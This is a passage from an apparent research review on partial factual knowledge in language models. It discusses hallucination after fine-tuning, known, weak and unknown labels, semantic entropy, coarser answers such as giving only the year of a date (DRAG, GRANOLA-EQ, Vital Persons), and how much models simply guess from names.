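|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

Long training on Unknown facts did the most damage, leaving the model wrong on nearly half of the test facts it had originally got right under every prompt. It learned Unknown facts more slowly than the others, so most of the harm came late in training and stopping early avoided it. The researchers think such examples train the model to produce answers it has no basis for. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, a later paper by Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues with some of the same authors, attributes these errors to existing knowledge degrading during training.

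Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model sometimes answered correctly, gave the best results, better than training on HighlyKnown facts, which it knew most securely. The gain came mainly on MaybeKnown test facts, where accuracy was 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown facts. Training on some facts can therefore make a model more reliable on other facts that it only sometimes got right.

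In a further test, half the training facts were Unknown, and the researchers replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". At its peak, the resulting model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It therefore got 36% of all the questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for a model trained on the original answers. Abstaining removed most of the errors but also some correct answers.

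Fine-tuning also tests the labels. After training on a natural mix of all four categories, the model's peak accuracy was 98% on HighlyKnown test facts, 68% on MaybeKnown, 14% on WeaklyKnown and 2% on Unknown. The order of the categories therefore held after further training. But these results come from a single model, and they don't show that there are four distinct states, because dividing a continuous scale into four ranges would produce the same order.

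### A map of 791,060 facts

Aijaz and colleagues applied a simpler version of the method on a much larger scale. They took 791,060 facts about Arab culture from Arabic Wikipedia and had a separate model write one question in Arabic and one in English for each fact. Five open models with 8 billion to 120 billion parameters each answered all of the roughly 1.58 million questions eight times. As before, a fact counts as known if at least 75% of the answers are right, and as weak if at least 25% but less than 75% are right.

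Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. These figures are somewhat too high because the automatic grader's errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. Popularity made surprisingly little difference. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the unknown share fell from 91% for the least popular tenth of the facts to 82% for the most popular tenth. Here too, popularity does not reliably indicate how often texts state a particular fact.

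*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* found that different models mostly lacked the same facts. It measured this with the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of facts in both of two sets divided by the number in at least one. Between models from different developers, the overlap was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts but only 0.16 to 0.61 for known ones.

Much of this contrast follows from the sizes of the sets. If two models each lacked a random 90% of the facts, their unknown sets would overlap by 0.82 and their known sets by 0.05. Aijaz and colleagues compared the overlap for each pair of models in Arabic with the overlap expected by chance, and found that it was further above chance for known facts (5 to 12 times the chance level) than for unknown facts (1.1 to 1.6 times).

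One model's results can still help to predict another's. A fact unknown to one model was also unknown to a model from another developer 76% to 99% of the time, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that the second model lacks every fact. In Arabic, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% for the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters to 12.9% for the one with 31 billion, but 83% of the facts were still unknown to the larger model. The smaller model also lacked 98% of those.

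### Spotting an unknown fact

A single answer can identify most unknown facts. When a model's one answer was wrong, the fact was unknown by the eight-answer test 91% to 97% of the time. Calling every fact unknown would have been right 71% to 88% of the time, so the single answer helps, but less than it first appears. This method also requires knowing the correct answer, so it helps researchers sorting facts but not someone asking a real question.

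A trained probe can be used without the model generating an answer. Aijaz and colleagues built probes to separate known from unknown facts, with AUROCs of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. Question length alone scored at most 0.58, and popularity at most 0.60. When the researchers compared only questions of similar length, the score for Gemma-4-31B fell to 0.83, so length explains some of the signal but not most of it.

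Some models can reason in text before they answer. Two of the three tested this way wrote about twice as much reasoning when they didn't know the fact. Gemma-4-12B averaged 1,062 tokens of reasoning on unknown facts in Arabic and 561 on known ones. For gpt-oss-120B the averages were 412 and 210, while Qwen3.6-35B showed no difference. Long reasoning may be a rough sign that some models don't know the answer.

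The extra reasoning seldom produced the right answer. At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts preceded a wrong answer, but a figure near 90% is guaranteed because a fact normally counts as unknown only if at most one answer in eight is right. Varying the amount of reasoning is a better test. In Arabic, raising gpt-oss-120B from low to high effort increased its average reasoning from 73 tokens to 1,420 and the share of facts counted as known from 11.5% to 16.1%. This gain may be overstated, because the researchers excluded about 16% of the questions after the model ran out of space at high effort.

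Models' admissions of ignorance were less dependable. Llama-3.1-8B used a phrase such as "I don't know" in at least one of eight answers for 51.5% of the facts it did not know in Arabic, but for only 5.0% in English. All five models admitted ignorance more often in Arabic, though the two Gemma models rarely did so in either language. The facts were the same in both languages, and the models knew only slightly more of them in English. A fluent English answer that admits no doubt is therefore weak evidence that the model knows the fact.

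### Whether "weak" is a real state

Telling known facts from weak ones takes more answers. For facts in these two groups, labels based on four answers matched those from the full eight-answer test 88% to 94% of the time, and labels based on one answer matched only 57% to 79% of the time. Some of the mismatch with one answer is unavoidable, because a single answer is either 0% or 100% correct and can never produce a weak label. The figures for four answers are inflated, because those four were among the eight that set the label.

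The retest with entirely new answers is a stricter check. For Gemma-4-12B, 93.3% of known labels stayed the same, compared with the 98.9% of unknown labels and 59.6% of weak ones mentioned earlier. To see how much of this sampling error could explain, suppose that a model gets a fact right on a fraction $p$ of draws, and that the draws are independent. The chance of a weak label is then the chance of two to five correct answers:

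$$P(\text{weak})=\sum_{k=2}^{5}\binom{8}{k}p^k(1-p)^{8-k}$$

| Correct on | Labelled unknown | Labelled weak | Labelled known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of draws | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% of draws | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% of draws | 4% | 82% | 14% |
| 75% of draws | 0% | 32% | 68% |
| 95% of draws | 0% | 1% | 99% |

If a model gets a fact right 20% of the time, the fact is about equally likely to be labeled weak (49.5%) or unknown (50.3%). Two tests of that fact would disagree about half the time, even if the model had not changed.

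The retest figure can help show what weak labels mean. If the model got every fact right on either less than 5% or more than 95% of draws, a weak label would be an accident, and a retest would repeat it at most 6% of the time. If weak facts were instead a distinct group that the model gets right on a little under half of draws, where the label is most stable, a retest would repeat it about 85% of the time. If rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the figure would be 65%.

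The measured 59.6% is far too high for weak labels to be due only to chance, so some facts have middling rates. It is also well below what a distinct group near the centre of the scale would give. But a tight group at about 24% would produce roughly the same figure, so the retest alone can't settle the matter.

Further evidence comes from a simulation that Aijaz and colleagues ran for another purpose. In it, the model first answers a question as a test, and the user receives a second answer only if the first was correct. Without the test, Gemma-4-12B was right on 8.5% of the Arabic questions and wrong on 90.3%. With it, 6.9% of the questions got a right answer, 1.6% got a wrong one, and the rest got no answer. The researchers describe this as a 56-fold reduction in hallucination. But the test requires the correct answer, and a system that already had it would not need to ask the model. The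 result is best read as a limit on what a perfect check of one answer could achieve.

In the same results, when the first answer was right, the second was right 81% of the time (6.9 out of 8.5). This would be only 8.5% if the model got every fact right at the same rate, and 100% if it got each fact right either always or never. Most correct answers must therefore come from facts the model usually gets right, with some from facts it gets right less often.

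The beta distribution, a standard family of smooth curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can reproduce this pattern. With parameters of about 0.02 and 0.24, it matches both the 8.5% and the 81%. The curve has a very tall peak at zero, a smaller one at 100%, and a low continuous stretch between them. It predicts that a retest would preserve 99% of unknown labels, 91% of known ones and 60% of weak ones, close to the measured 98.9%, 93.3% and 59.6%. The match is rough evidence, since the simulation's figures are for Arabic only and other curves might fit too. Still, a continuous scale cut at two thresholds can account for the unstable weak labels without a separate middle state.

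On this evidence, the boundary is sharp for most facts and graded for a minority. The choice of facts and settings affects how large that minority looks. Obscure facts about Arab culture cluster at zero, while SliCK, which uses more ordinary questions, places 40% of facts in its two middle categories, though it also defines those categories more broadly. A lower temperature makes the boundary look sharper by pushing facts towards the ends of the scale. Xue and colleagues used 0.2, compared with 0.7 for Aijaz and colleagues.

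### A histogram with two peaks

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, report an even clearer division, though they measured entropy rather than correctness. Their program has one model write questions for another and uses the entropy of each reply to learn what to ask next. They ran it on three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters. A histogram of more than 2,000 replies has one peak at entropies below 40 and another above 170, with only about 20% of the questions in between. They conclude that the zone of ambiguous knowledge is narrow.

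The search itself probably produced some of this gap. The program earns a reward equal to the change in entropy from one reply to the next:

$$r_t=\lvert E_{t-1}-E_t\rvert$$

Moving from a question with an entropy of 30 to one with an entropy of 200 earns 170 points, while moving from 30 to 100 earns only 70. A program that maximises this reward will learn to jump between the extremes and avoid questions with middling entropy, even if a model's knowledge has no gap at that level.

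The two groups of questions also differ in kind. One low-entropy example asks which treaty ended the Russo-Persian War. High-entropy examples include "Are there limits to human creativity?" and a question about the challenges that telemedicine might face. These have no single correct answer, so a model could know telemedicine thoroughly and still have many ways to begin its reply, just as there are many ways to continue the sentence "Vänern is".

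Length probably widens the gap further. Wang and Lu define entropy over the model's vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the entropy of a single token can't exceed about 17 bits, so values near 200 must be totals over many tokens. An essay about creativity will have a higher total than the name of a treaty simply because it is longer.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Russia and Persia fought several wars that ended in different treaties, so the low entropy on that question shows at most that the model settled on one of them.

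A histogram for questions chosen without the search would be a useful control. Wang and Lu did ask the models random questions from a popular science book, but they report only the average entropy in each round, and a middling average could come from middling values or from a mix of very high and very low ones. They also tested entropy on sets of answerable and unanswerable questions written by people. On one set, KUQ, it correctly classified 78% of the unanswerable questions but only 61% of the answerable ones. If there were a clean gap at the edge of a model's knowledge, entropy should have separated the two kinds of question better.

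Two peaks can appear without such a search. *ListQA* (2026) scores models on questions whose answers are lists, and the strongest models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, tended to get a list either largely right or entirely wrong. Most of the other models had many scores of zero and a spread of partial scores. But each score measures how complete one answer was, and some zeros came from badly formatted lists. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated.

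### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure how much a model's answers differ in meaning, so that different wordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. They sample ten answers at temperature 1, and a second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together as answers about the capital of France. Semantic entropy is the ordinary entropy of these groups, where each group's probability is the total probability of its answers, scaled so that all the groups add up to 1. If the token probabilities aren't available, using the share of answers in each group works about as well.

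Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. The method also worked on single details in longer texts. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, they wrote questions that the claim would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and measured how much the answers disagreed. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

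For partial knowledge, the method's weak point is the rule that each answer must imply the other. "1 December 1958" implies "1958", but "1958" doesn't imply any particular day, which is why the method separated the two correct answers about BSkyB's launch. The three dates for Mark Bils all imply "born in 1958", but the method ignores this agreement because it discards implications that run in only one direction. None of the dates implies another, so they form three groups and get the highest entropy possible for three answers, the same as three dates in different centuries would get.

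Sampling only a few answers can also hide differences in how uncertain models are. Suppose one model knows only the year a person was born and considers all 365 days equally likely, while another considers every day in a forty-year span equally likely. Their true entropies are 8.5 and 13.8 bits, but ten draws would put both at about 3.3 bits, the most that ten answers can show. A histogram of such scores could have a peak at the top only because the scores can't go any higher. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) reports that the usual approximations underestimate semantic entropy, and that a correction now exists.

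The program that compares answers can also make mistakes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that this step limits current methods more than the formula that follows it. A standard implication checker gave an average similarity score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. A general-purpose tool for comparing sentences made the opposite mistake and scored pairs of contradictory answers at 0.91. When Hoche and colleagues trained a model specifically to compare answers, the best method using it had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method.

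That comparer wouldn't recover partial knowledge, though. Hoche and colleagues trained it on the assumption that all correct answers to a question belong in one group that excludes every wrong one. It would therefore treat "22 March 1958" as no closer to Bils's real birthday than a date in 1940.

*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that standard implication checkers often treat nearby dates as equivalent. If a model gave several nearby dates for a birthday, counting them as the same answer would make it look more certain than it is. The paper instead converts every date to a fixed format and compares year, month and day separately, but only to the level of detail in the reference answer. A full date therefore counts as correct if the reference is only a year and the years match, but an answer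 with the right year and the wrong day gets no credit if the reference is a full date. A small further step would be to compare all the sampled dates by year as well, which would show the agreement among the answers about Bils.

### Errors that rephrasing repairs

All the answers in a semantic entropy calculation come from one wording of the question. Kim and colleagues varied the wording as well, which shows how many errors changing the prompt can fix. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and short factual questions, with ten paraphrases of each. The models gave the right answer at least once for 62% of the questions they had originally got wrong. For another 36%, they were wrong every time and never expressed doubt. For the remaining 2%, they never gave the right answer but expressed doubt at least once.

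By this test, most of the errors concern facts that the models could produce, but seldom reliably. Among the questions that a model first got wrong but answered correctly under some rephrasing, the median share of correct answers across 30 paraphrases was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama. Aijaz and colleagues would label a fact unknown about 59% of the time if a model got it right on 17% of draws, and about 72% of the time if it got it right on 13%. They would therefore label as unknown many facts that count as accessible under this test.

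Some of the repairs are probably lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues checked that their paraphrases didn't make the right answer more likely on average, but this only rules out accidental hints.

The share of errors that repetition can correct also depends on the questions. In the Arabic and English tests, the models gave no correct answer in eight draws for 91% to 98% of unknown facts. Those facts were more obscure than most trivia, and each question kept the same wording across draws. Researchers still disagree about whether the facts are absent from the models or merely hard to recall.

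Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The share of errors that persisted under every variation without any expression of doubt fell from 36% to 4%, and the share with some expression of doubt rose from 2% to 32%. This suggests that the models can often signal ignorance when asked to, but the test is lenient because it requires only one admission among all the variations. The share of errors that rephrasing corrected hardly changed, which was bound to happen because a single correct answer puts a question in that group however often the model expresses doubt.

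Seven detection methods that rely on uncertainty missed, on average, half of the errors that remained after the invitation, compared with 36% of the errors that rephrasing could repair. The first figure is imprecise because the methods' results varied widely and the remaining errors were only 4% of the total. In a real conversation, though, a user sees one answer to one wording and can't tell from it whether another wording would have produced the right date.

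## Evidence from scoring answers at several levels of detail

Repeating or rephrasing a question shows whether a model can produce the full answer. Researchers can grade the same answer at more than one level of detail to find out whether the model knows a less specific version.

### Questions with answers from fine to coarse

Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers ordered from most to least specific. The list for the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis is Westcliff-on-Sea, then Essex, then England. The list for the name of August von Hayek's child is Friedrich Hayek, then "an economist".

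The researchers started from an existing question set, EntityQuestions, and dropped questions whose answers were already coarse, such as which continent a place is on. For the rest, they looked up short descriptions of the subject and the answer in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A language model, PaLM 2-L, then used the descriptions to write coarser answers. It was instructed to stop before the answers became trivial, such as "a writer" for who wrote a book. The questions have 2.9 answers each on average. In a manual check of 124 questions, every answer was correct, but 6% of the questions had a trivial answer and 9% had answers at the wrong level of detail.

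Let $i^*$ be the position on the list of the finest answer that the model's answer matches. Accuracy is 1 if there is any match and 0 otherwise. Informativeness gives less credit for coarser matches:

$$\text{informativeness}=\begin{cases}e^{-\lambda(i^*-1)} & \text{if there is a match}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The parameter λ sets how fast the credit falls. If λ is 0.69, each step halves the credit, so Westcliff-on-Sea gets 1, Essex 0.5 and England 0.25. Every step reduces the credit by the same proportion, however much information it loses. Going from Friedrich Hayek to "an economist" loses far more information than going from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex, but both halve the credit.

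Lists like these are needed because automatic similarity measures can't reliably tell a correct but coarse answer from a wrong one. BLEURT, for example, gave an average score of 0.28 to correct answers that were coarser than the reference and 0.26 to wrong answers. None of GRANOLA-EQ's 16 question types has a date as its answer, however, so it doesn't test for the kind of error that ChatGPT made about Mark Bils.

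### Combining several answers into one

Yona and colleagues also proposed a way to make a model's answers coarser when it is uncertain, called Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question at a temperature above zero.
2. Ask a language model for the most specific answer that is consistent with all of them.
3. If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, return "IDK", for "I don't know".

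In an example from the prompt, the sampled birthplaces are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin. A majority vote would return Hamburg, while DRAG should return Germany.

The researchers tested DRAG on two sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023. With greedy decoding, accepting coarser answers raised the models' accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, because they seldom gave such answers. Accepting them raised accuracy by nearly 20 points when the models used DRAG.

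This figure compares two ways of grading DRAG's answers, so it overstates DRAG's advantage over greedy decoding. In the medium-sized model, DRAG cut wrong answers from about 50% to about 36%. Correct coarse answers rose from 5% to 20%, and the model abstained on 7% of questions. By subtraction, answers correct at the finest level fell from about 45% to about 37%, so DRAG removed some right details along with many wrong ones.

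The researchers ranked subjects by how often people viewed their Wikipedia pages. As popularity fell, DRAG's accuracy at the finest level of detail dropped steeply, while the share of its answers that were correct at any level flattened out. They concluded that the models know something about even very rare subjects, though only coarsely.

Guessing could produce the same pattern. A Russian-sounding name is as good a clue to an unknown person's birthplace as to a famous person's, so guesses based on names should be right about equally often at every level of popularity.

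### Where sampled answers agree

Ellinger and Groh tested dates as well as places, with newer models. Their Vital Persons set covers 1,640 prominent people from a Wikipedia list of important articles and takes their dates and places of birth and death from Wikidata. They used four open models: LFM2.5 (1.2 billion parameters), Ministral 3 (3 billion), Qwen3.5 (9 billion) and Gemma 4 (31 billion).

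For each question, researchers drew 20 answers at temperature 1 and looked for the most specific value that at least 16 of them shared. For example, all 20 of Gemma's answers put the death of the film director David Lean in April 1991, but fewer than 16 gave the same day, so the shared value was "April 1991". Lean died on 16 April 1991, but Gemma's greedy answer was 20 April.

The researchers trained the models on these shared values, and the number of training questions at each level shows where the samples stopped agreeing. The percentages here cover only date questions on which the samples shared some value.

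| Finest shared value | LFM | Ministral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5% | 30% | 56% | 59% |
| Month | 5% | 14% | 7% | 12% |
| Year | 34% | 40% | 32% | 25% |
| Decade | 16% | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| Century | 40% | 8% | 2% | 2% |

For a quarter or more of these questions, each model's answers agreed on the year but not on the month or day, as with the invented painter whose ten dates all fell in 1931. This pattern is common even in the largest model and for people famous enough to be on such a list.

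Agreement among a model's answers shows only that the model is confident. All 20 of Gemma's answers put the birth of the chemist Harold Urey in 1898, but he was born in 1893. Ellinger and Groh measured how often the coarser part of an answer was right by cutting each model's greedy answers off at a fixed level of detail. Cutting dates to the year raised accuracy from 38.36% to 74.53% for Ministral, from 61% to 84% for Qwen, and from 50% to 83% for Gemma. So more than half of the wrong dates from each of these three models had the right year.

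Some of these answers may have been correct. If Wikidata gives only a year for a historical figure, the test counts any full date as an error because nobody can check the day. Shortening the answer to the year removes these errors too.

### How sure a model should be before naming the day

Accuracy alone would favour very coarse answers. LFM got 87% of dates right when the researchers cut its answers to the century, but the century of someone's birth is seldom what a user wants to know. Ellinger and Groh therefore value a correct answer by how much it narrows a range of 1,000 years. If an answer leaves a range of $w$ years, its value is

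$$G=\frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(1000\times 365)}$$

A correct answer that gives the day narrows the date to 1/365 of a year and scores 1. A correct answer that gives only the year scores $\log 1000/\log 365{,}000$, or about 0.54. A correct month scores 0.73, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. An abstention scores 0. Any wrong answer scores −1, so a date with the right year but the wrong day scores the same as a date in the wrong century.

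Suppose a model is certain of the year and has a probability $p$ of being right about the day. Giving the year earns 0.54. Giving the full date earns $p-(1-p)$ on average, so it is the better choice only if

$$2p-1>0.54,\quad\text{or}\quad p>0.77$$

A well-calibrated model that gives the same day in six samples out of ten would score 0.2 on average by naming that day and 0.54 by giving only the year. If its only alternative were to abstain, the confidence threshold for naming the day would be 0.5. Having a coarser answer available raises that threshold.

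The threshold for naming the month is even higher. A model certain of the year should add the month only if it is at least 89% sure of it, because a month adds less information than a day but an error is penalized just as much. If the model is only 90% sure of the year, its threshold for the day drops to 69%, since the year might be wrong too. If it is less than 65% sure of the year, it should abstain.

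These thresholds depend on the penalty for errors. A model that is certain of the year should name the day if it is at least 54% sure of it when there is no penalty, and at least 88% sure when the penalty is 3. The formula also assumes that information is equally valuable to everyone, but a year alone may be useless to someone filling in a form, and the day adds little for someone estimating a person's age.

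### Training models to give coarser answers

Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned each model to give the most specific value that 16 of its 20 samples had shared. When at least 16 samples gave usable values but too few agreed on any value, the training answer was "I don't know". They chose these answers without checking whether the answers were true, so the training mostly taught the models to express what they already tended to say. They also added between 69 and 85 GRANOLA-EQ questions for each model.

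They scored the results with and without the penalty for errors, and the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers. The table gives results on people the models had not seen in this training. Utility is multiplied by 100, and the last column gives the utility of cutting all the original answers to the best single level of detail.

| Model and question | Correct | Wrong | Utility | Utility with a fixed cut |
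|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM, dates | 14% → 56% | 86% → 14% | −74 → 3 | 3 |
| Ministral, dates | 38% → 70% | 61% → 10% | −24 → 30 | 15 |
| Qwen, dates | 61% → 70% | 39% → 20% | 20 → 38 | 29 |
| Gemma, dates | 50% → 63% | 48% → 36% | −3 → 16 | 30 |
| LFM, places | 31% → 48% | 65% → 8% | −34 → 10 | −8 |
| Ministral, places | 44% → 32% | 56% → 6% | −12 → 5 | −4 |
| Qwen, places | 40% → 65% | 59% → 18% | −19 → 12 | −8 |
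| Gemma, places | 59% → 61% | 40% → 39% | 19 → 17 | 19 |

The three smaller models improved mainly by making fewer errors. After training, Ministral gave fewer correct places but far fewer wrong ones, because it abstained on about 62% of the place questions. Qwen's correct dates carried slightly less total information than before, but it made half as many errors.

Further training alone did not produce these gains. LFM did slightly worse after training on its own greedy answers, left at their original level of detail. For Gemma, however, cutting every date to the year worked better than training. For places, instructing Gemma to give a broader answer when unsure of the details also worked better, with a utility of 33 compared with 17 after training.

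DRAG, which used 20 samples for every question, beat fine-tuning on places for Ministral and Qwen and on both kinds of question for Gemma, although the difference for Gemma could be due to chance. It did much worse than fine-tuning on dates for Ministral.

The researchers then asked the models about authors, spouses, owners and record labels, which the training had not covered. Accuracy rose in all four models, from 7% to 38% for LFM, 12% to 36% for Ministral, 20% to 53% for Qwen and 25% to 36% for Gemma.

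After training, Gemma abstained on only 3% of these questions, down from 51%. It gave more right answers, but its wrong answers rose from 24% to 61%, more than three extra wrong answers for every extra right one. Ellinger and Groh suggest that the agreement threshold may have led it to answer too often.

The make-up of the training data may also have contributed. Gemma gave consistent answers about most of the famous people in Vital Persons, so only 2% of its training answers about them were "I don't know", compared with 22% for LFM. Gemma may have learned to answer nearly every question.

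Even so, training was more likely to make an answer coarser when the model had been less confident in the original. The researchers measured confidence by token probabilities and compared the least confident quarter of each model's original answers with the most confident quarter. On the four new kinds of question, the odds that training made an answer coarser were 11.3 times as high for Qwen's low-confidence answers as for its high-confidence ones, and between 4.2 and 4.9 times as high for the other models. For example, if 10% of Qwen's high-confidence answers became coarser, an odds ratio of 11.3 would mean that about 56% of its low-confidence answers did.

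The link was weaker on other question sets, and on SimpleQA the odds ratio for LFM was only 1.3. The ratios were above 1 in every comparison, even after the researchers allowed for the length and detail of the original answers. Some of the ratios on TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions, could be due to chance. The models' confidence therefore contains some information about how much detail to give. But using it doesn't prevent errors like Harold Urey's birth year, which was still wrong after training changed Gemma's answer from "January 29, 1898" to "1898".

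### Making long answers less specific

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some well supported and others invented. A single claim can also be partly right. In February 2023, Google's chatbot Bard wrote that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The telescope had taken pictures of such a planet, but they were not the first.

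*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) describes a method that makes such edits automatically. A model writes an answer, splits it into short claims that each state one fact about one thing, and rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. For each claim rated below a chosen threshold, it writes increasingly coarse versions, going from "3 March 1920" to "March 1920", "1920" and "the 1920s", and rates those as well. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold, or drops the claim if none does. The model then combines the remaining claims into a new answer.

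To measure errors, a separate program searched Wikipedia for support for each claim. On 500 claims that the researchers also checked by hand, 92% of those it accepted were correct, and it accepted 91% of the correct ones. To measure the information kept, they estimated how far each claim narrows down the possible subjects. If $E$ is the set of all people in Wikidata and $E_c$ is the set for whom claim $c$ holds, the information is

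$$I(c)=1-\frac{\log|E_c|}{\log|E|}$$

Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39, and "born in England" scores 0.28.

The researchers tested five models on biographies and on questions about other subjects, comparing error rates across the full range from keeping little information to keeping all of it. Making claims less specific gave an average error rate 21% lower than deleting them on biographies, and 13% lower on the other questions. The largest reduction was 36%, for GPT-5.2 on biographies. A version of DRAG adapted to long answers did worse. When both methods kept the same amount of information, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher on biographies and 26 points higher on the other questions.

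A biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b shows how much information the method can remove. About 70% of the original claims lacked support, including a birth date of 4 August 1899, which had the right year but should have been 7 July. At a threshold of 75, the date became "the 1890s", which removed the error but also the correct year. The biography still gave Cukor's date of death as 11 August 1993, ten years too late, because the model assigned that date high confidence. At a threshold of 98, the share of unsupported claims fell to 17%, but only 18% of the information remained, including the vague claim that Cukor was an older adult at the end of his life.

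In *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler scheme in which each claim has one coarser version. A program scores how well the available evidence supports each version, and the system then keeps the claim, replaces it with the coarser version or omits it. The researchers used separate examples to set the two score thresholds for these decisions. They chose the most useful pair for which they could be reasonably confident that fewer than 10% of the remaining claims were unsupported.

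They applied this to GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 questions, which contained 11,705 claims. The share of unsupported claims fell from 7.7% to 1.4%, while the answers kept 94% of their detail. On a utility scale that gives 1 for a supported claim, 0.6 for a supported coarser one and −1 for an unsupported one, the average score rose from 0.846 to 0.913. Deleting doubtful claims without offering coarser versions raised the score nearly as much, to 0.902. Abstaining from whole answers lowered it to 0.607.

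Coarser versions added little because the system seldom used them. The published totals imply that it made about 260 claims coarser and removed 620. Even a perfect judge of the evidence could have saved only about 250 of the roughly 900 unsupported claims by using their coarser versions. Most of the unsupported claims were therefore wrong or unverifiable at the coarser level too, rather than sound general statements with a wrong detail added.

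That result concerns evidence outside the model, so we can infer little from it about how much GPT-5.4 itself partly knows. It does show that a model's unsupported details don't always come with a correct, more general fact. Huang and colleagues also warn that vague answers can make a weak system look trustworthy, and recommend reporting both how much detail remains and how much of it is supported.

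### Coarse answers are easier to guess

*Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) measures how much a name alone can help with such guesses. A simple classifier learned from about 60,000 names which letter patterns go with which nationalities, and had no other information about the people. Given new names, it picked the right nationality out of 99 for 48% of people, the right region out of 14 for 68%, and the right continent out of 6 for 77%.

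The letter-based classifier's accuracy therefore rose by 29 percentage points as the answers became coarser, although it had no information about the people beyond their names. GPT-4.1-mini did better, getting 76% of the nationalities right when asked directly, and *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) reached 82% with a method that draws on a model's associations with a name. Some of these correct answers may come from recognizing the person, so the classifier is a cleaner test of guessing.

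Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, found that such guesses had affected earlier research. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may know about the author or may only be responding to a Swedish-sounding name. The researchers re-examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier work had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 probably relied on such cues, and that 365 concerned facts so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized them.

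A model can name the correct city by guessing. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) gives the example of Enrico Fermi, whose Italian name might lead a model to suggest Rome as his birthplace. The paper notes that a good model should make such educated guesses about facts missing from its training data. In tests by Ellinger and Groh, all 20 of Gemma's answers put Fermi's birth in Rome, but that agreement alone isn't enough to tell whether Gemma remembered the fact or inferred it from his name.

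The researchers also compared their models with fixed generic answers, such as "an author" for the writer of any book and "someone" for anyone's spouse. In this comparison, a correct answer beats a wrong one or an abstention, and the more specific of two correct answers wins. The researchers counted the generic answers as always correct. These answers won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. They beat the trained Gemma on 64% of questions and lost on 32%. Against the trained Qwen, they won on 48% and lost on 33%.

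Training also appears to help less under this comparison. Qwen's accuracy on these questions rose by about 33 percentage points, but the share of its answers that were both correct and more specific than the generic ones rose by only 13 points, from 20% to 33%. Much of the rest of the gain came from answers no more specific than "an author".

Giving a more specific answer than the generic one doesn't prove knowledge either. When asked who wrote *Henriade*, an epic poem by Voltaire, LFM first named Jean Racine, and after training it answered "a French author". That is correct and more specific than "an author", but a model could have guessed it from the French-looking title alone.

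The information measure used by Goren and colleagues has the same problem. It compares a claim with everyone in Wikidata, so "born in Sweden" earns the same credit for Astrid Lindgren as for someone whose name doesn't sound Swedish. A measure of partial knowledge would have to compare the claim with people who have similar names.

### What would show partial knowledge

Accuracy on coarse answers is evidence of partial knowledge only if it exceeds what a model could achieve without information about the particular subject. Zucchet and colleagues could calculate this baseline exactly because they had invented the people and their attributes. For real people, researchers would need to estimate it on the same questions at each level of detail. They could train a predictor on other people, giving it the name and the wording of the question. They could also ask the model about invented people with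 similar names, as Saynova and colleagues did. If a model answers "Russia" as readily for an invented Ivan Petrov as for a real one, its answer about the real Petrov is little evidence that it knows about him.

A rough correction shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a model knows the answer for a share $k$ of people, and guesses correctly at a rate $g$ for the rest. Its accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)g$, so

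$$k=\frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

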